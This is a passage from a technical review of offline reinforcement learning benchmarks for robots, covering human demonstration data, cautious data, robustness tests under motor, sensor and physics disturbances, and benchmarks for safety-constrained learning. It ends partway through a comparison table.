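Demonstrations usually succeed, so a completion reward may give an offline method little to learn from. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore made a dataset with one success and one failure from each starting position. A method that used the rewards well could discard the failures. Plain behaviour cloning, which copies successes and failures alike, succeeded 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.7 per cent for BCQ and 6.0 per cent for CQL.

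They also separated the operators by skill. On Square, behaviour cloning scored 58.7 with 100 demonstrations from the two best operators. Adding 100 from the two worst lowered that score to 46.7 and BCQ's from 32.0 to 15.3, but raised the score of behaviour cloning with memory from 66.0 to 73.3. Demonstrations from less skilled operators can therefore help or harm on the same task, depending on what the method can represent.

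These results date from 2021, and the algorithms have since improved, but researchers still use the data. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) tests a new offline method on 900 of the six-person demonstrations, using images from two cameras. JumpStart's results on human data also fit the older pattern, since the designs of ACT and VQ-BeT address problems that such data pose.

### Cameras, kitchens and play

*D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) is a later attempt to replace D4RL with more realistic tasks. The paper criticises D4RL's walking data for coming largely from training runs and its mazes for being limited in difficulty and variety. D5RL simulates three commercially made robots: a four-legged A1, a Franka arm in a kitchen and a cheaper WidowX arm that sorts shoes and toys.

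The kitchen data comes from close to 20 hours of people steering the arm in virtual reality. The 1,000 "play" episodes come from operators of different skill, who handled two to six objects in no particular order. The observations are camera images, and the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera angles change between episodes. In the "partial" task, the arm must manipulate four objects that no operator handled together in a single recorded episode.

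| Task | BC | IQL | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL's kitchen data with cameras, mixed | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| New kitchen, expert demonstrations | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| New kitchen, play, mixed | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.057 |
| New kitchen, play, partial | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Sorting, scripted data | 0.152 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| A1 walking | 1.006 | 0.962 | 0.068 | 0.549 |
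| A1 running | 0.684 | 0.932 | −0.067 | 0.002 |

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that current offline methods don't reliably beat imitation on realistic robot tasks. On the camera-based tasks, IQL beats behaviour cloning only once in this table, by a margin about as large as the variation between training runs. But IQL does much better than imitation in the running task, where the A1 must go at 1.25 metres per second, faster than any target speed in its training data. A Q-learning method with a diffusion policy also beat imitation on a second sorting dataset, scoring 0.25 against 0.084.

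The results don't isolate the effect of human data. CQL scores 0 on D4RL's kitchen recordings when it has to work from camera images, and several methods fail on sorting data generated by a script, not a person. The new kitchen changes the cameras, the objects and the data together, so any of them could explain the low scores. But anyone deploying a kitchen robot would also face all three changes at once.

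### Cautious data from the same three robots

*NeoRL* (2021) uses limited data from cautious policies, similar to what a company running real machinery would have. It includes Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so its results show what happens when the data become narrower but the robots stay roughly the same.

In their 2026 paper on robust model learning, Qiao and colleagues ran largely the same algorithms on both suites. The table shows their totals divided by the number of datasets, twelve for D4RL and nine for NeoRL. MOPO, RAMBO, MOBILE and the paper's own method, ROMI, are model-based.

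| Algorithm | D4RL average | NeoRL average |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| IQL | 59.2 | 51.2 |
| MOPO | 64.1 | 28.7 |
| RAMBO | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| MOBILE | 71.5 | 50.7 |
| ROMI | 79.5 | 52.5 |

All four model-based methods beat CQL and IQL on D4RL, but three of them fall behind on NeoRL. ROMI's lead over CQL shrinks from 20 points on D4RL to less than 1 on NeoRL. Absolute scores aren't comparable between the suites, but the change in ranking is informative.

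The ranking of MOPO and CQL reverses between D4RL and NeoRL even when D4RL's random and medium-replay data are excluded. Those data cover many actions, which might have favoured the model-based methods. On D4RL's three medium datasets, which each record a single frozen agent, MOPO averages 72.8 and CQL 57.8. On NeoRL's three medium datasets, MOPO averages 29.6 and CQL 53.5. This is probably because a model trained on cautious behaviour has data on few of the actions that the policy would try, so it predicts their results poorly.

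Newer model-based methods do much better on cautious data than earlier ones did. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares thirteen methods on NeoRL's walking robots. The best is VIPO, a model-based method, which averages 73.3, compared with 56.1 for CQL and 28.5 for MOPO, an earlier model-based method. A method's D4RL score was a poor predictor of how well it would learn from cautious data.

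Its successor, NeoRL-2, moves further from the walking robots, with tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. In these tasks, actions take effect after a delay and outside disturbances interfere. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), some tasks also impose safety constraints. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) compares its own method with seven existing ones. The strongest existing method is TD3+BC, from 2021, which beats EDAC and MOBILE even though both have done very well on D4RL's walking robots. The paper's own method beats TD3+BC and is best on four of the seven datasets.

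Selective reporting also occurs with realistic suites. *Quantile Q-Learning* covers all three D4RL robots at three quality levels but only two of the NeoRL-2 tasks.

### Play data with unreliable rewards

Play data usually have no rewards, so someone has to add them. In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) tried this with CQL, using six hours of recordings in which a person steered a simulated arm around a table, opening drawers and switching lights without any set task. To label the recordings, they trained an image classifier to recognise success from a small set of expert demonstrations.

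The classifier found almost every real success (recall 0.98), but 59 of every 100 frames it marked as successes were wrong (precision 0.41). The researchers also cut the continuous recordings into artificial episodes. Every CQL run then diverged rapidly.

They blame the false rewards, which the value network spread to other states, along with the scarcity of real successes and the usual overestimation of unfamiliar actions. The artificial episodes may have contributed too, since CQL also failed on walker2d-medium after Li and colleagues deleted the falls.

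The divergence is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that wrong rewards often do little harm, because that finding depended on recordings that stop when the robot fails. Recordings of continuous play don't stop at failure, so a robot can keep to behavior found in the data indefinitely without opening the drawer.

This result comes from one algorithm with poor labels, and Chandra and colleagues call the comparison unfair to offline methods. Their method, DiWA, had a better classifier, with a precision of 0.89. It started from a policy trained to imitate 50 expert demonstrations of each skill, then trained further inside a learned model of the scene. Its average success rate across eight simulated skills rose from about 55 to 84 per cent without further interaction. Offline improvement from play data is therefore possible, but here it needed expert demonstrations and a much more reliable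 reward.

DiWA also includes a small test on a physical robot, a Franka arm. The researchers recorded four hours of play with the arm and trained it to open a drawer, close the drawer and push a slider. They tested each skill 20 times for each of three training runs, and training inside the model substantially improved all three skills. Sixty trials per skill are enough to detect a large improvement but too few to rule out a rare, damaging failure.

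The simulated experiments show one way such a failure could arise. Without a term that kept the policy close to the imitated one, its success rate stayed high inside the learned model but dropped considerably in the actual environment, because the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors. Chandra and colleagues therefore advise testing intermediate checkpoints on the real robot, which requires the trial runs that offline learning was meant to avoid.

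### The case for simple quality levels

A defender of D4RL could answer that simple data make failures easier to diagnose. If an algorithm does well on hopper-medium but badly on hopper-medium-expert, the mixture of policies is probably the cause, because the robot and the reward are the same in both. A failure in D5RL's kitchen could come from the cameras, the changing objects, the operators or the rare rewards. Simple tests also take little enough compute to repeat many times. Even Rafailov and colleagues chose fairly light simulations for this reason, and kept every experiment under 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

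This is a good argument for controlled experiments, but it requires D4RL's quality levels to be better controlled than they are. Hopper-medium and hopper-medium-replay differ in average score, size and number of recorded policies, so any of these could explain why an algorithm does worse on the second. Robomimic's operator groups are better controlled, with 100 demonstrations of the same task from each group. They also differ in operator skill, which matters outside a simulator.

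Testing one factor at a time also misses problems that appear only when factors combine. Wrong rewards did little harm on hopper-medium, where the recordings stopped at each fall. CQL diverged on DiWA's play data, which combined wrong rewards with artificial episode ends and few successes, and passing a separate test for each factor would not have ruled out that divergence.

The remaining use for simple levels is to discard weak methods before running a realistic test. That works only if methods rank in roughly the same order on both. A team that kept only the D4RL leaders would have discarded TD3+BC, which did best of the existing methods on NeoRL-2.

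## Tests that change the environment after training

Perturbation tests change the robot after training to measure the effect of environment shift, which standard scoring leaves out. Researchers train a policy on standard data, freeze it, alter one thing in the simulator, and measure how far the return falls. Using data from people or cautious policies changes what the learner sees during training, but the robot it controls afterwards is still the one in the recordings.

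These tests can alter the actions, the observations, the body or the physics. For example, a motor may deliver less torque than the policy commands, a sensor may report the wrong angle, a joint may jam, or the floor may become slippery. Random tests sample the size of the disturbance to estimate how much a typical fault reduces the policy's performance. Worst-case tests use a program to search within set limits for the disturbance that most harms that particular policy's performance, which gives an estimate of how bad a fault of that size can get.

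A frozen policy can't learn about the fault, but it still reacts to the effects. If a weak knee lets the hopper's torso sink, the next state shows a lower torso, and the policy may push harder. Whether it pushes correctly depends on what it learned about such states.

### Motors that are too weak or too strong

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, simulated motor faults on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They altered every commanded action $a_t$ as follows:

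$$a'_t = a_t + \delta \odot a_t$$

Here $\delta$ contains one number per joint, and $\odot$ denotes joint-by-joint multiplication. The numbers stay fixed throughout each episode. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, they lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so each motor delivers between 70 and 130 per cent of the commanded torque. For Ant, the range is −0.5 to 0.5.

The worst-case search uses differential evolution. It starts with a population of random disturbances, 45 for Hopper and 120 for Ant. It creates new candidates by combining existing ones, runs the policy under each, and keeps a new candidate if it lowers the return further. Over 30 generations, it tries more than a thousand disturbances on Hopper.

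The study trained three offline algorithms (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) on D4RL's expert data and three online algorithms (SAC, TD3 and proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) in the undisturbed simulator. The table shows each group's average return, with 1,000 test episodes per policy and condition.

| Robot | Training | Undisturbed | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
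| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are significantly more vulnerable than online ones to both random and worst-case disturbances. The worst-case results on HalfCheetah and Ant clearly support this, but on Hopper both groups lose about 85 per cent of their return in the worst case. Under random disturbances, the offline policies lose 28 to 36 per cent and the online policies 17 to 33 per cent, a much smaller gap than in the worst case on HalfCheetah and Ant. The offline HalfCheetah policies still get higher returns than the online ones under random disturbances, because they were much faster to begin with.

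The worst-case returns are very low. A hopper that stood still would earn about 1,000, more than twice as much as any of the six algorithms. An ant also gets a point per step for staying up, so the ants trained offline score over 2,000 points less than they would have by standing still.

### Expert data or offline training?

The same study also trained the offline algorithms on medium-expert and medium data. Each cell in this table gives the average undisturbed return, then the average worst-case return.

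| Robot | Expert data | Medium-expert data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 → 376 | 2,289 → 462 | 1,733 → 649 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 → 595 | 9,756 → 1,817 | 5,536 → 3,281 |
| Ant | 4,467 → −1,280 | 4,323 → 1,459 | 3,980 → 1,711 |

The ranking of the datasets reverses under the most damaging fault on all three robots. Training on expert data gives the highest return without disturbances and the lowest under that fault.

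These figures also weaken the claim that offline training makes policies more fragile than online training does, because this appears to be true only when the data come from an expert. In the worst case, policies trained offline on medium data keep 37 per cent of their return on Hopper, 59 per cent on HalfCheetah and 43 per cent on Ant, compared with 14, 58 and 25 per cent for the online policies.

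Ayabe and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to coverage, since medium and medium-expert data include a wider range of states and actions than expert data. But coverage can't be the whole explanation. A medium-expert dataset is supposed to contain the medium data plus expert data, so it should cover at least as much as the medium dataset. Yet policies trained on medium data have the higher worst-case return in eight of the nine pairings of robot and algorithm.

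Alternatively, a slower gait may leave more margin for error. The half-cheetahs trained on medium data run at about half the speed of those trained on expert data, so a mistimed push may do less harm. Disturbing the SAC agent that recorded the expert data could separate the explanations. If that agent fails as badly as the agents trained on its data, the fragility comes from the gait, which the offline learners copied.

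### Adding disturbances to the data

Online training often makes policies more robust by disturbing the robot while it learns. To try something similar offline, Ayabe and colleagues altered the actions in the expert datasets by up to 30 per cent and trained on the result. Random alterations made little consistent difference. Average worst-case returns rose from 376 to 444 on Hopper and from 1,689 to 2,036 on Ant, where the limit was 30 per cent, but fell from 595 to 437 on HalfCheetah. Policies trained with worst-case alterations performed poorly even without a fault, with average returns of only 454 on Hopper and 857 on HalfCheetah.

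The study changed the recorded actions but kept the original rewards and next states. If the expert commanded a torque of 0.5 and the study changed it to 0.65, the dataset pairs 0.65 with the movement that 0.5 produced. The learner gets false information about what the motors do and no example of how to recover from a fault. The experiment therefore shows that relabelling actions doesn't help, though recordings of a robot that had walked with faulty motors might.

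### Practising with the fault

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, argue that pessimism can prevent a policy from compensating for a fault. If a knee motor delivers only 70 per cent of the commanded torque, producing a torque of 0.5 requires a command of about 0.71. A policy that has to stay close to the data won't give that command if the recorded actions in that state all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. No policy could produce a torque of 0.8 with this motor, because that would require a command of about 1.14 and the limit is 1.

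Their remedy is to add online training. They trained TD3+BC on expert data, then dropped its imitation term and trained it online for a million steps. The table lists normalised scores, first without disturbances and then in the worst case.

| Further training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 111.1 → 13.7 | 96.6 → 12.1 | 119.9 → −21.0 |
| Online, no disturbance | 88.5 → 16.7 | 92.7 → 41.0 | 127.7 → 32.9 |
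| Online, random disturbances | 102.5 → 57.4 | 93.7 → 51.7 | 134.2 → 56.2 |
| Online, worst-case disturbances | 84.3 → 83.5 | 89.7 → 55.3 | 130.0 → 91.6 |

Training with worst-case faults gives the highest worst-case scores but lowers the hopper's score by 27 points when there are no faults. An adaptive schedule, which makes disturbances more frequent only while the policy is improving, avoids about half of this loss. After three million steps, the hopper trained on this schedule scores 97.5 without disturbances and 81.5 in the worst case.

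Ordinary online training also helps HalfCheetah and Ant considerably, even though the robots encounter no faults during it. This supports the idea that the narrow expert data causes part of the weakness. But a million steps of this training amounts to more than two hours of continuous hopping, with many falls.

### Errors in what the robot senses

Sensor errors are easier to defend against offline than weak motors. If an angle reading is wrong by half a degree, the right action usually stays almost the same, so a policy can gain robustness by responding smoothly to small changes in its input, without needing actions outside the data. A weak motor requires a different command in the same state.

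*RORL* (2022) smooths the policy and its value estimates across nearby states, and lowers the value estimates for disturbed states to keep the method pessimistic. The resulting policies withstood several kinds of worst-case sensor error. They also matched or beat earlier methods on standard benchmarks with fewer value networks, so robustness to sensor errors needn't greatly reduce performance when there are none.

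The apparent strength of such a defence depends on the attack used to test it. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) describes an attack that uses the agent's own value network to find a small observation error leading the policy to its worst action. If the network is inaccurate, as is common in offline learning, the attack uses the wrong error and the policy looks safer than it is. The paper therefore adds an attack based on a separately trained, more accurate value function. Differential evolution avoids the problem by measuring real returns, but it needs many more test episodes.

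### Changed bodies, gravity and friction

Some studies of changed bodies and physics use training data from two environments. This differs from testing a frozen policy trained on standard data, because the training data already includes variation in the physics.

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, combine both problems. Their method, DROCO, trains on a tenth of a D4RL dataset from the normal robot and about a million steps from an altered one. For each step taken by the altered robot, several learned models predict where the same action would have taken the normal robot. DROCO then reduces the step's value according to the worst prediction. After training, the researchers freeze the policy and disturb the normal robot in one of three ways:

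- **Joints:** some joints can move through only part of their usual range.
- **Body shape:** some parts of the body change size.
- **Worst-case value:** after each step, the test replaces the next state with the nearby state that has the lowest estimated value.

The main comparison uses expert data from the normal HalfCheetah and from a version with one thigh joint almost locked. OTDF and IGDF are earlier methods that select the steps from the altered robot's data that best match the normal robot. Most of the table's scores under disturbance are calculated from the reported percentage drops.

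| Method | Undisturbed | Joints, easy level | Body shape, easy level | Worst-case value, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTDF | 79.6 | below 40 | 30 | 21 |
| DROCO | 67.4 | 54 | 39 | 42 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | below 24 | 10 | 8 |

DROCO loses 19.3 per cent of its score under the easy joint change and 42.1 per cent under the easy body-shape change, the mildest of three levels. Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the training data, which included a robot with a restricted joint but none with a different shape. The body-shape result is therefore the better guide to how DROCO would perform under an unanticipated fault.

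Fragility also depends on the amount of training data. Qiao and colleagues trained IGDF on hopper-expert data together with recordings from a hopper with restricted joints. An easy body-shape change lowered the score by 21.8 per cent when IGDF was trained on all the data from the normal hopper, and by 66.9 per cent when it was trained on only a tenth of it. Zhang and colleagues had found that, under standard scoring, training on a tenth of halfcheetah-medium worked almost as well as training on all of it. The two studies used different algorithms and datasets, but a dataset large enough for a good standard score may be too small for robustness.

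**Gravity and friction.** The ODRL benchmark multiplies gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, test seven methods on it, including their own, LoDADA. Each method learns from a million steps in the normal environment and 5,000 steps in the altered one, and is then tested in the altered one. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method adapts to a known change when data from the altered environment is already available.

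LoDADA groups similar states and keeps more of the normal environment's data from groups where the two environments behave alike. The table compares it with IQL trained on the combined data.

| Gravity multiplied by | HalfCheetah, IQL | HalfCheetah, LoDADA | Hopper, IQL | Hopper, LoDADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 23.4 | 37.7 |
| 0.5 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 17.8 | 43.7 |
| 2 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 17.0 |
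| 5 | 20.9 | 71.1 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

A score of 100 here is the return of an expert trained in the altered environment, so a low score means a much better policy was possible. LoDADA averages 37.7 and IQL 28.0 over all 32 gravity and friction tasks. No method scores above 10 on Hopper at five times normal gravity or friction. Even with data recorded under the new conditions, these methods often score less than half as high as the expert.

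In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scale the robot's mass after training while keeping all networks fixed. Their method, also called GEM, proposes many actions in each state and picks one that has a high estimated value and resembles the data. In this test, GEM and behaviour cloning both scored close to zero on AntMaze, and Wang and colleagues call the AntMaze part of the test uninformative. Under standard evaluation, GEM reaches the goal in 66 per cent of AntMaze episodes on average.

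An ant that falls at once and one that stops just short of the goal both score zero. Behaviour cloning's standard score on the larger mazes can also be zero already, which leaves little room for it to drop. The AntMaze result is therefore weak evidence about any method's sensitivity to mass.

### Mazes with missing regions and moved walls

Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of D4RL's large ball maze with the training data removed from three circular regions, including one around the goal. The maze is unchanged, so this tests state shift. The ball starts at a random place and has to cross areas missing from the training data.

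"Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares Diffusion-QL, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, with SRDP, a variant introduced in the paper. SRDP also trains the network to reconstruct the state from its internal representation. This makes the network less likely to ignore the state and produce actions that are merely common in the data.

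| Ball maze, large | Diffusion-QL | SRDP |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 189.1 | 203.6 |
| Three regions removed | 13.1 | 35.0 |

On the incomplete data, SRDP scores 35.0, which is 167 per cent higher than Diffusion-QL, but both methods score more than 80 per cent lower than they do on the complete data. SRDP's advantage is also uncertain, because its standard deviation over five training runs is 28.2 and its score is the best result from several settings. The setting that scored 203.6 on the complete data scores 23.9 on the incomplete data.

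Removing the data around the goal makes the test unusually hard. The ball earns reward only at the goal, so if the removed circle covers the whole goal area, the remaining recordings contain no reward. A policy may then fail because it can't handle unfamiliar states or because the data doesn't indicate where the goal is, and the score doesn't show which.

ODRL also has ant mazes with changed walls. Xia and colleagues trained policies on data from D4RL's medium maze plus a small dataset from one of six new layouts, and the LoDADA method had the highest total score. The ant can't sense walls, so it needs data from the new layout. These tests measure how well a method uses that data, so they don't show what a policy trained only in the old maze would do at a newly blocked corridor.

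### Whether standard scores predict robustness

The motor-fault study reports each algorithm's return before and after the disturbance, so the two rankings can be compared. The table gives Kendall's tau between these rankings, calculated from the returns, for the study's six algorithms, which were trained offline on expert data.

| Robot | Undisturbed and random | Undisturbed and worst case |
|---|---|---|
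| Hopper | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | −0.73 |
| Ant | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Standard returns predict the ranking under random faults fairly well. On HalfCheetah, however, the worst-case ranking is nearly the reverse of the standard one. Of the six methods, PPO has the lowest standard return, 6,822, and the highest worst-case return, 5,985.

Among the three offline algorithms, TD3+BC has the highest undisturbed return on all three robots and also performs best under random faults. It has the highest worst-case return on Hopper and HalfCheetah too, although its lead on Hopper is only 3 points. Standard returns are therefore usually a good basis for choosing between these algorithms, but a poor one for choosing between datasets, because expert data led to the worst failures.

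Tuning may affect these rankings. The study used a software library's default settings, and IQL's return on Hopper medium-expert data corresponds to a score of 28, compared with the 107.4 that Wang and colleagues list on the same kind of data. A better-tuned IQL might rank higher both before and after disturbance.

Results from the tests with altered bodies are also mixed. OTDF scores 12 points higher than DROCO on the undisturbed half-cheetah but lower under all three disturbances in the table. On Walker2d, DROCO leads OTDF by 7 points without a disturbance and by about 38 under the worst-case value disturbance. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) tests offline imitation on a walking robot whose body mass increases after training. At the larger increases, a method designed to withstand such changes matches or slightly beats a more general one, an advantage that a test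 at normal mass would not reveal.

### How closely the disturbances resemble real faults

A constant loss of torque is a plausible model of a worn or badly calibrated motor. The worst-case combinations of losses are less likely to occur by accident. If the worst case required the loss in each of the ant's eight motors to fall within a particular tenth of its range, independent random faults would produce it about once in 100 million episodes. For the hopper's three motors, they would produce it about once in 1,000 episodes, often enough for a large fleet of robots to encounter it regularly. Real faults can also share a cause. For example, a weak battery reduces every motor's torque together, a pattern that independent random draws will rarely reproduce.

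The ODRL changes are extreme for most uses. A tenth of normal gravity is weaker than the Moon's, and five times normal is about twice Jupiter's. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which studies online learning, varies Walker2d's mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, and treats anything outside 0.8 to 1.2 as beyond the training conditions. These changes are closer to what a heavy load or a worn foot might cause, and a policy's failure at five times normal gravity is weak evidence of whether it could carry a load.

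Other tests make changes that more clearly resemble real physical conditions. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* tilts gravity for a four-legged robot, which has the same effect as putting it on a slope. It also softens or stiffens the ground and limits the range of the motors. The almost locked thigh joint in DROCO's training data resembles a seized bearing.

Delays are a more serious omission. Ayabe and colleagues point out that real motors respond late and an offline policy trained without this lag may fail badly on hardware. Their later method handles only constant changes in torque and would have to be reformulated to handle delays or motors that reach their limits. In both studies, the fault is also present from the first step of the episode, when the robot is upright and nearly still. The policy would have much less time to recover if a motor failed mid-stride.

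## Measuring safety separately from reward

Most of the perturbation tests measured how much return a policy lost, but return is a poor measure of harm even in an unperturbed environment. Suppose three hopper policies each average a return of 1,617, a D4RL score of about 50.

- The first hops at about 0.6 metres per second and never falls, so every episode returns 1,617.
- The second hops at about 2.2 metres per second and returns 3,234 in half its episodes, but falls at once in the other half.
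- The third is just as fast and falls halfway through every episode.

| Measure | Slow and steady | All or nothing | Falls halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1,617 | 1,617 | 1,617 |
| Fall rate | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Average episode length (steps) | 1,000 | about 500 | 500 |
| Average return in the worst tenth of episodes | 1,617 | about 0 | 1,617 |
| Steps per episode above 1 metre per second | 0 | about 500 | 500 |

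Researchers could calculate all of these measures from the test episodes they already run. Only the fall rate separates all three policies, but it doesn't work for HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early. The worst-tenth return reveals the weakness of the second policy, which is the kind that a short trial can wrongly favour. The last measure requires researchers to define a violation, which here is a speed above 1 metre per second.

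### Costs and cost limits

Safe reinforcement learning makes that decision explicit with a *cost*, a signal separate from the reward that marks unsafe events. The main offline benchmark with cost labels is DSRL, from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its tasks ask for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

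Here $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are the total reward and total cost of an episode $\tau$, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The policy should maximize reward while keeping its average cost within the limit.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the MuJoCo-based suite that supplies 21 of DSRL's 38 tasks. Five of the 21 are velocity tasks, in which Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and a swimming robot earn more reward by moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. The paper describes the cost as the robot's speed, but its results look more like a count of steps above the limit. One HalfCheetah robot earned a return of 3,025 at zero cost, which would be impossible if all movement had a cost.

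The other 16 tasks use a simple "point" robot or a small car, which must reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in a circle. Costs come from entering hazardous areas, hitting pillars or touching fragile vases. In the circle tasks, the reward is highest along a circle that extends beyond the safe zone. *e-COP* (2024) describes a similar task with a cost of 1 whenever the robot's sideways position exceeds a limit smaller than the circle's radius. The best safe path therefore partly follows the edge of the zone.

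Eight of DSRL's remaining tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has similar robots and shorter episodes. The other nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assigns a cost to collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

Unlike a fall, a safety violation doesn't end the episode. One car-circle dataset includes an episode with a cost of 400 in 500 steps. Keeping a policy close to such data doesn't make it safe, because the data include entire unsafe episodes.

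### Recording cautious and reckless behaviour

Liu and colleagues collected the robot data by training agents online with several safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They then merged the recordings and removed episodes whose total reward and cost were close to those of others. The hopper data, for example, contain 2,240 episodes with costs up to 250. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver. The data therefore range from cautious to reckless behavior, but the robot data still come from agents trained on the task that the benchmark scores.

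DSRL also includes filters that make the data worse in controlled ways. One creates "tempting" data by deleting the higher-reward half of the low-cost episodes, so that safe behaviour appears to bring little reward. On the Bullet tasks, policies trained on these data usually had higher rewards and higher costs. Another filter relabels up to 10 per cent of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this greatly reduced reward and raised cost for CPQ, a method that penalises unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones. Wrong cost labels can thus do serious harm, although wrong rewards had little effect on some D4RL datasets.

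### Scoring reward and cost together

DSRL reports a normalised reward and a normalised cost for each policy. The reward is scaled so that the lowest return recorded on the task is 0 and the highest is 1. The normalised cost is the policy's average cost divided by the cost limit, and a policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. Safe policies rank above unsafe ones regardless of reward.

Liu and colleagues tested each method with three cost limits (20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites) and averaged the results. This averaging can hide a violation. A policy with a cost of 30 under all three Safety-Gymnasium limits has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. The table therefore lists the policy as safe, even though its cost exceeds the strictest limit by half.

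Discounting creates another difference between training and scoring. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the constrained problem is usually defined with discounted costs, whereas the benchmark adds up undiscounted ones. DSRL converts the limit by assuming that costs arrive at a constant rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of 2. A policy that incurred a cost of 1 on each of the last 500 steps, and none before, would meet that limit with a discounted cost of about 0.65, but its undiscounted cost would be 500.

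### The first results

Several methods in DSRL adapt ordinary offline algorithms. BC-All clones every recorded episode, and BC-Safe clones only those within the cost limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts actions from a desired return and a desired cost. BCQ-Lag adds a cost penalty to BCQ and adjusts the penalty's weight according to how far the estimated cost is above or below the limit. The table gives the normalised reward for four walking robots, with the normalised cost in brackets.

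| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.65 (6.39) | 0.97 (13.10) | 0.79 (3.88) | 0.98 (3.72) |
| BC-Safe | 0.36 (0.67) | 0.88 (0.54) | 0.79 (0.04) | 0.98 (0.29) |
| CDT | 0.63 (0.61) | 1.00 (0.01) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.98 (0.39) |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.78 (5.02) | 1.05 (18.21) | 0.79 (0.17) | 1.02 (4.15) |
| CPQ | 0.14 (2.11) | 0.29 (0.74) | 0.04 (0.21) | −1.01 (0.00) |

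BCQ-Lag would rank first on HalfCheetah by reward alone, but its safety cost is 18 times the limit. CDT earns almost as much reward with hardly any violations. Ranking by cost alone is also misleading, because CPQ has no violations on Ant but earns far less reward than the worst episode in the data.

BC-Safe is the only method whose average cost is within the limit on each of the three suites, which together contain 38 tasks. It still exceeds the limit on seven tasks, and its rewards are usually lower than CDT's. Liu and colleagues suggest that methods based on value estimates do badly because the limit makes them sensitive to small errors. If a method underestimates the cost of an action, it applies almost no penalty and the policy takes risks, but if it overestimates the cost, the policy does very little.

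### Avoiding states from which harm is inevitable

A limit on average cost doesn't identify the moment when an accident becomes unavoidable. A car three metres from a wall at motorway speed has incurred no cost yet, but no action can save it. Recent methods try to recognise such states. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use the following value:

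$$V_h^{*}(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

The function $h$ is −1 in a safe state and 25 in a state with a cost. The maximum of $h$ is taken over the path ahead, which gives the worst state on that path, and the minimum of this value is then taken over all policies. If that minimum is above zero, every policy eventually reaches a state with a cost.

Their method, FOCAL, estimates this value from the recorded actions. It trains the policy to earn more reward in states that still have a safe way forward, and to reduce the violation in the others. Both objectives include an imitation term like the one in TD3+BC. When the policy is in use, FOCAL generates candidate actions, discards those it estimates to be unsafe, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If none appears safe, it takes the least dangerous one.

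The tests used limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites, which are stricter than DSRL's. The table compares FOCAL with CDT and two other recent methods: FISOR, which also estimates which states are still safe, and LSPC, which imitates recorded actions with extra weight on the better ones.

| Task or average | CDT | LSPC | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
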